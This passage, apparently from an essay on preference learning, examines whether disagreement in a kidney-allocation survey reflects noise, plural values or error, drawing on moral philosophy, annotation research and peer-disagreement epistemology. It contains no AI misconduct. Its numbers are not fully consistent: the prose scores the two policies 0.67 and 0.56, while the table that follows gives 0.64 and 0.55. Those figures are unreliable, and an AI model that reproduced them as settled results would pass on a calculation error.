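Setting these to 63% and 22% gives r = 0.87 and s = 0.67. So about two thirds of people lean towards A, one third lean towards B, and everyone goes against their own leaning 13% of the time.

| Reading | What the learner assumes | Two answers from one person differ | Mistaken answers |
|---|---|---|---|
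| Noise | A is better, and each answer has a 63% chance of being right | 47% | 37% |
| Plural values | A is better by the values of 67% of people, B by the values of 33% | 22% | 13% |
| Error by the minority | A is better, and 33% of people consistently miss this | 22% | 37% |
| Error by the majority | B is better, and 67% of people consistently miss this | 22% | 63% |

The pure noise model fails because people contradict themselves much less often than it predicts. The models in the other three rows fit the answers equally well because they contain the same two groups, giving the same answers with the same probabilities. They differ only in whether a group's leaning counts as a value or a mistake, so the evidence ratio between them is 1 for every possible set of answers, as in the earlier example, where a reluctance to swerve could be either a bias or a duty.

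The two-group model is too simple, since twenty of the 52 respondents never wavered on this pair, more than a shared 13% slip rate would produce. With a more detailed model, the learner could still describe any lasting tendency a person has as either her values or her error.

Anyone who thinks there is one right answer has to conclude that people make a lot of errors. If 100 people had each answered once and split 63 to 37, at least 37 of them would be wrong, whichever answer is right.

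Real splits can also mix noise, plural values and error. Suppose 67 of 100 people lean towards A because they care most about years of life. Another 22 lean towards B because they care most about who has waited longest. The last 11 also care most about years of life, but lean towards B because they wrongly believe that someone who has waited seven years will die soon without the kidney. At the same slip rate, 37 people answer B. About 8 of those answers are slips by people who lean towards A, 19 fit the speaker's own values, and 10 come from the false belief, but the learner's data show only the total.

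### The case for noise

Random slips explain some of the disagreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, trace them to inattention, unclear guidelines and errors in running the task. Researchers who treat disagreement as noise usually take the majority label, have annotators discuss each case until they agree, or set aside the items that divide people most. Kraus and Kroll point out that all these methods assume the labels reveal a single hidden quantity.

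The main argument for pooling moral verdicts, which Noothigattu and colleagues quote, is that individual mistakes cancel out in the aggregate. This is a good argument about wavering in a person's own verdicts, but pooling doesn't cancel the lasting differences between people, which account for slightly more than half of the disagreement about this pair.

Treating the whole split as noise also makes the learner far too confident. Suppose 100 people split 63 to 37 in favor of A, and the learner assumes each person is independently right 63% of the time. It would then treat the 37 dissenting judgments as random errors, and even prior odds would become about a million to one that A is better.

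### The case for plural values

Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other values are all genuine but conflict, and that no common measure settles every conflict. If he is right, two people could weigh years of life against waiting time differently without either having overlooked anything. David Wong, who defends a form of relativism, holds that more than one morality can be true, although human nature and the need to cooperate rule many out.

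The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces to G. E. Moore the objection that relativism makes disagreement disappear. If Jane says that eating meat is wrong and means only that she disapproves of it, Eric can accept what she says and still eat meat. Yet they seem to be arguing about the same thing. Some relativists reply that their attitudes clash even if both statements are true. Others say that Jane and Eric dispute a single claim whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it, so any one assessor can count at most one of them as right. A learner that has to issue its own verdict is also an assessor, so it still needs to adopt someone's standards.

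Annotation researchers have reached similar views from practical experience. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty criticised the assumption that every item has one correct label and argued that disagreement among annotators carries information. Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" so that people would stop treating all such differences as a problem to remove.

Kraus and Kroll think how to treat disagreement depends on the task. Counting how often the name Susan appears in a document has one correct answer, so any disagreement is noise. Deciding whether a sentence is sexist requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, and Kraus and Kroll say such tasks have no single correct label. They warn against using stricter rules to force agreement. In one case they describe, researchers rated television violence so consistently that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos*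 in the same category as a crime series, which few viewers would accept. Kraus and Kroll also reject treating every response as equally valid, because some annotators in any task will misread the question.

Their argument works well for building systems that users agree with. A company that wants its filter to match its users' idea of sexism should learn that idea, whether or not it is mistaken. But a judgment that draws on someone's upbringing can still be wrong, since an upbringing can teach people to overlook an injustice.

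Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried to predict which arguments would divide people. Annotators had marked the values behind each argument, such as achievement or concern for others. The researchers used eight common values and the four annotators whose work overlapped most, and counted an argument as subjective if at least one annotator differed from the rest.

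Models trained directly to predict disagreement reached an F1 score of up to 0.80, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.51. Models that predicted each annotator's labels and then checked whether they differed scored only 0.25 to 0.36, though part of this gap may come from the researchers balancing the training data only for the direct models. So the researchers could often predict that an argument would divide people, but not by predicting each person's labels. They cite value pluralism as a reason to treat such differences as legitimate, but their results fit equally well with disagreement caused by ambiguous or easily misread arguments. Under their definition, a single careless click can also make an argument "subjective". The labels describe which values an argument appeals to, not whether its conclusion is right.

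### The case for error

The philosopher John Mackie used disagreement to argue that there are no objective values. In his *argument from relativity* (1977), he compared two explanations of why moral codes vary so much. One is that people perceive objective values, but most perceive them badly. The other, which he thought much more plausible, is that moral codes reflect ways of life. On this view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

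The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement points out that Mackie's explanation is neutral about whether moral facts exist. People could have picked up their views from their way of life even if some of those views are true. Like the evolutionary argument, Mackie's explanation therefore makes verdicts weaker evidence of an independent moral fact but doesn't show that there isn't one.

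In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) defends the view that there are objective moral truths and argues that realists can easily explain disagreement as error. Moral questions are complicated, people reason badly or are manipulated by others, and many find it hard to imagine being in someone else's position. Enoch also suggests that disagreement may be what we should expect from creatures with our limitations, in which case agreement needs explaining instead.

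The explanation he develops furthest is self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give away almost everything they own to relieve famine. If they are right, admitting it would force people either to give up most of their belongings or to see themselves as terrible, which explains why nearly everyone disagrees. The same mechanism could explain what impressed Mackie, because people have an interest in not condemning the way they live.

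If interests distort moral beliefs, as Enoch proposes, people's views should tend to match what benefits them, a prediction that could have turned out false. Enoch says it would be surprising if the American South had opposed slavery while the North defended it, or if the rich were socialists and the poor libertarians. He adds that people also disagree more about science when their interests depend on the answer, as with some creationists.

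This explains disagreement over slavery or taxes well, but it hardly applies to the kidney pair, because the patients were fictional and the respondents had nothing to gain from either choice. If a third of the respondents were wrong about who should get the kidney, something else must have caused their error.

Realists could say instead that the kidney question has no definite answer, but Enoch doubts that this helps in general. If it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, people who think it definitely permissible and people who think it definitely wrong are both mistaken, so the realist has to explain more error. His objection is weaker for the kidney question, because the survey required people to choose, and someone could have picked A without believing it was definitely the better choice.

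### Disagreement that survives ideal conditions

Philosophers call a moral disagreement *radical* if it would persist even if everyone involved were informed, impartial and reasoning well. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich think some real disagreements are probably radical, which would make it harder to believe that they result from error. Their main example comes from research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the "culture of honor" among white people in the American South, where men are expected to answer insults with force.

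The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes a field experiment in which Nisbett and Cohen wrote to hundreds of employers as a job applicant with a criminal record. In one version of the letter, he had killed a man who claimed to be sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to a fight. In the other, he had stolen a car because his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones towards the killer, but not towards the thief.

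The entry then considers the usual ways of explaining the disagreement away. Partiality doesn't seem to explain it, because the employers were sympathetic towards a stranger. Both groups presumably agreed about what had happened, and there is no evidence that southerners reason less well. The entry tentatively concludes that the difference lies in people's values.

Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser object that the data show a difference in how strongly people disapprove of violence after an insult, which may not be a real moral disagreement. In a likelihood model, the two groups could even give the killing the same value but have different thresholds for excusing it. Fraser and Hauser prefer the example of a study by Linda Abarbanell and Hauser, which found that rural Maya people in Chiapas, Mexico, judged harmful actions no worse than failures to act that caused the same harm. Nearby urban Maya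 and Western internet users judged the actions substantially worse.

Robson (2022) defends the realist view that ideal judges would agree. He argues that responses to the "Magistrate and the Mob", a case about punishing an innocent person to prevent a riot, reflect defects such as partiality that ideal judges wouldn't have. He also expects cultures to disagree for a while even if there is one truth, because individuals and groups are at different stages of moral development. This explanation is hard to test without already knowing which stage is more advanced.

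### What a judge should infer from a peer's dissent

For someone taking part in a disagreement, the dissent of a capable person is itself evidence. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that because people respond imperfectly to incomplete evidence, the disagreement of other competent people should often make us much less confident.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends a precise version called the equal weight view. You and a friend, who judges horse races as well as you do, watch the same race. You think Horse A won and she thinks Horse B did. Elga says you should now be 50% confident that you are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If each of you has a reliability of 0.8 and you err independently, your verdict favours A by 4 to 1 and hers favours B by 4 to 1, so they cancel.

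Elga's main argument is against favouring your own judgment. Suppose you are 70% confident of being right whenever you and another judge disagree about who won a race. After many races, you would be almost certain that you are the better judge, though nobody had ever told either of you who won. Elga calls this absurd, because comparing your opinions with the other judge's gives you no evidence about which of you is more reliable.

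Under Elga's equal weight view, your confidence that you are right in a disagreement should match how likely you would have thought yourself to be right before considering the question, given what you later learn about the circumstances of the disagreement. This doesn't always mean splitting the difference. If you work out that your share of a restaurant bill is $28 and your friend says $280, you can reasonably think she made the mistake, because before doing the sum you would have expected an answer that struck you as absurd to be wrong.

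Sarah McGrath applies a similar principle to ethics. She holds that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than to think you are. She concludes that many people lack knowledge about contested issues such as capital punishment and eating meat. She doesn't extend this to every moral belief, because she doesn't count someone as a peer if almost nobody shares their view, however clever they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement cites studies that found clear majority views among experts on several of the issues she calls contested, so her argument may cover fewer questions than she thinks.

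Elga himself doesn't think the equal weight view requires people to suspend judgment on every moral controversy. Someone who disagrees with you about abortion probably also disagrees with you about many related questions, and you think she is wrong about those too. You therefore rarely regard her as a peer on this subject, even if you admire her intelligence.

A learner with no moral views of its own can't escape this way, because it has no opinions on the related questions that it could use to judge one side less reliable. If it uses the majority's verdicts on those questions to judge the minority less reliable, it comes close to the self-confirming reasoning that Elga objects to.

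Conciliation also assumes that both people are trying to answer the same question. If you care most about years of life and your friend cares most about waiting time, her vote for Patient B is little evidence that you have misapplied your own values. So a judge has to decide whether the disagreement comes from plural values or error before she can decide how much to defer.

### Do people still disagree when they agree on the facts?

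Plural values and error predict different things if we change more than who answers and how often. Most obviously, we could give everyone the same factual beliefs. The philosopher Richard Boyd expects agreement on non-moral facts to eliminate almost all ordinary moral disagreement. This is sometimes plausible, since two cultures might treat their dead differently only because their beliefs about the afterlife differ.

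The best-known attempt to check whether a moral disagreement comes from a factual one is a 1954 study by the philosopher Richard Brandt, who lived among the Hopi in the American Southwest. Doris and Stich (2005), in *Empirical Perspectives on Ethics*, describe his finding that Hopi children sometimes tied a bird to a string and played with it so roughly that it died, and that adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this. The Hopi didn't think that birds feel no pain, or that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering. They seemed to regard animals as closer to humans than white Americans did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude.

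Brandt warned that ethnography makes such conclusions uncertain, and he might have missed a relevant belief. But even Enoch, who defends realism, finds it overwhelmingly unlikely that sharing all the facts would end moral disagreement. He says that teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would not make the Nazi support human rights.

Everyone in the kidney study read the same descriptions and still disagreed. Some may have assumed, for example, that a patient who has waited seven years must be close to death, which the descriptions didn't rule out. Researchers could state each patient's life expectancy without a transplant and see whether support for B falls. If it did, that would be good evidence that some of the 37% support for B rested on a factual error.

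If the split persisted, they would have ruled out only the factual errors they had thought to correct. A person can know every fact and still give one of them too much weight. She can also know a fact without being vividly aware of it, and Brandt's own account of ideal conditions requires vivid awareness. The test also assumes that facts and values can be cleanly separated. Whether a remark was an insult, for example, is partly a factual question and partly a moral one.

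### Does the split follow groups or interests?

If people have different values, their verdicts should follow those values. Kraus and Kroll expect disagreement about religious language to correlate with where annotators live and who they are. Clark Barrett and others compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones and found that whether someone had done harm on purpose mattered a great deal in some, including both Western ones, and little or not at all in others. Among the kidney respondents, each person's weights on the patients' features helped predict which pairs that person would waver on.

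This is evidence against noise, but not against error. People learn mistakes from their parents and neighbours just as they learn values. Slaveholders' verdicts on slavery would have closely followed both their region and their personal priorities. A model that gives each group its own answer key would fit those verdicts well, even though they were wrong.

A more informative test is whether verdicts follow interests. If support for a practice comes mainly from people who profit from it, and falls when researchers ask them about a case in which they don't, Enoch's self-interest explanation becomes more likely. If people hold a view against their own interests, or apply it equally to strangers, self-interest is a poor explanation and plural values become more plausible. The letters about the killer and the kidney verdicts point toward plural values.

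Even this test requires a moral assumption. People with a stake in a question may be biased, but they may also understand it better. Patients who have spent years on dialysis have an interest in how hospitals allocate kidneys, and they also know what waiting for one is like. Researchers who exclude these patients as biased assume that their interest matters more than their knowledge.

### Does reflection move people one way?

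If one side is making a mistake, careful thought should lead more people away from that side than towards it. If both sides have understood the question but have different values, most people should keep their views after thinking carefully.

Wavering between answers can look like moral progress. Of 100 people who split 63 to 37 between A and B on the kidney pair, about 22 would change their answer if researchers simply asked again, 11 in each direction. That is 17% of those who chose A, but 30% of those who chose B. A researcher who held a discussion before asking again and compared these percentages could conclude that reflection favours the majority, even if nobody had reflected. She should compare the number of people switching each way, and include a control group that answers twice without a discussion.

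Philosophers know each other's arguments and have spent years on them, yet they still disagree about whether consequences alone make an act right and about what justice requires. Reflection doesn't seem to remove this disagreement. Derek Parfit replied that people have pursued moral reasoning free of religion for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement.

Realists also point out that people have converged on some questions, such as slavery. Opinion has moved far in one direction, as the error reading predicts. But a defender of Mackie can say that ways of life converged first and moral opinions followed. The realist needs evidence that people changed their minds because of the arguments, not because their economies stopped depending on slaves.

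Experiments give no simple answer either. Reflection didn't reduce the effect of question order on the judgments of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants. It did make them judge pushing a man in front of a boxcar more harshly, but a committed utilitarian would say that this strengthened a mistake.

The test assumes that reflection leads towards the truth more often than away from it. People can also change their minds in a discussion because they want to fit in with the majority, or because one side has better speakers. Researchers can reduce these influences by balancing the arguments and keeping final answers private. Defining good reflection is harder, because anyone who does so takes a side in philosophical disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether emotion distorts moral judgment or informs it, and about whether a person has to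 make her beliefs systematic before they count as well considered.

### Do both sides endorse the same change?

In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed asking people which values are wiser to act on in a given situation, rather than which option is right. A chatbot interviews each participant about what she would pay attention to when making a hard choice, and summarises her answer as a value. Other participants then read about someone who moves from acting on one value to acting on another, and say whether that person has become wiser. The answers form a *moral graph*, in which the values are points and each arrow leads from a value to one that people consider wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried the method with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion.

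For the kidney pair, the values might be "help whoever gains the most years" and "help whoever has waited longest". Suppose most people in both groups think that someone who switched from the second value to the first would have become wiser. We would expect this agreement if one side had overlooked something. If each group instead thinks that switching to its own value would make someone wiser, the graph has arrows both ways and plural values are a better explanation, though two groups that were each confident in an error would also produce this pattern. Both values might also have arrows to a third, such as "help whoever would suffer most without the kidney". The original split could then mean that both groups had seen only part of what matters.

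The learner can get information from this test that verdicts on cases don't provide, because a person can report that a different value would improve on her own. People who concede this speak against their present view, so their testimony deserves more weight than that of people who think everyone else should become like them.

But a judgment about who has become wiser is still a moral judgment, so the learner needs a likelihood model for it too. Agreement between the two sides is evidence of error on one of them if people recognise wisdom with a reliability above 0.5, but a shared prejudice can lead both sides to call the worse values wiser. In a slaveholding society, both might say that a boy who stopped pitying slaves had grown up. A learner that uses the graph has to assume that people judge changes in values more reliably than they judge acts. This seems plausible for someone who has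 lived by both values, but less so for someone who has only read a short story about them.

### What a learner should do with the split

If a split is noise, the learner should average the answers. More answers will bring it closer to the truth, and when it has to act, it should choose the option the average favours.

If people have different values, the model should keep the distribution of those values instead of estimating a single correct answer. It should still correct for answers that people give by mistake. In the two-group model, 67% of people lean towards A but only 63% of answers are A, because wavering pulls the shares of answers towards an even split. An assistant that serves one person can then use her values, but a hospital that serves everyone has to choose a fair procedure for combining them, and the distribution doesn't determine which procedure is fair.

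If some people are wrong, the learner should look for better judges instead of only counting opinions. Better judges might be people who know more about transplants, have nothing to gain, or have changed their minds after hearing both sides. However, a designer may choose the people who agree with her.

The learner usually won't know which reading is right. Suppose it gives plural values a probability of 0.5, error by the minority 0.3 and error by the majority 0.2. It needs a policy for many pairs like this one, and can either always choose A or hold a lottery that gives A a 67% chance. If there is a right answer, let choosing the right patient be worth 1 and choosing the wrong one 0.

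When values are plural, the comparison depends on what matters. Always choosing A scores 0.67 and the lottery about 0.56 if what matters is how often a randomly chosen person gets the result she favours. If each group should instead get its share of the decisions, we might score the lottery at 1 and keep the score for always choosing A at 0.67.

| What matters if values are plural | Expected value of always choosing A | Expected value of the lottery |
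|---|---|---|
| How many people get what they favour | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Whether each group gets its share | 0.64 | 0.77 |

So a learner that is certain about the probabilities can still be unsure what to do, because the choice also depends on what is fair between people with different values. The calculation also treats a unit of fairness as equal to a unit of moral rightness, which is another moral assumption.

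The same numbers can be used to work out when it is worth finding out more. If the learner would otherwise always choose A, knowing for certain who is wrong would change its decision only when the majority is wrong, which has a probability of 0.2. That knowledge is therefore worth at most 0.2 per decision. This could justify a long inquiry before a hospital adopts a policy for thousands of patients, but not a delay that would make one patient miss her chance of a transplant.
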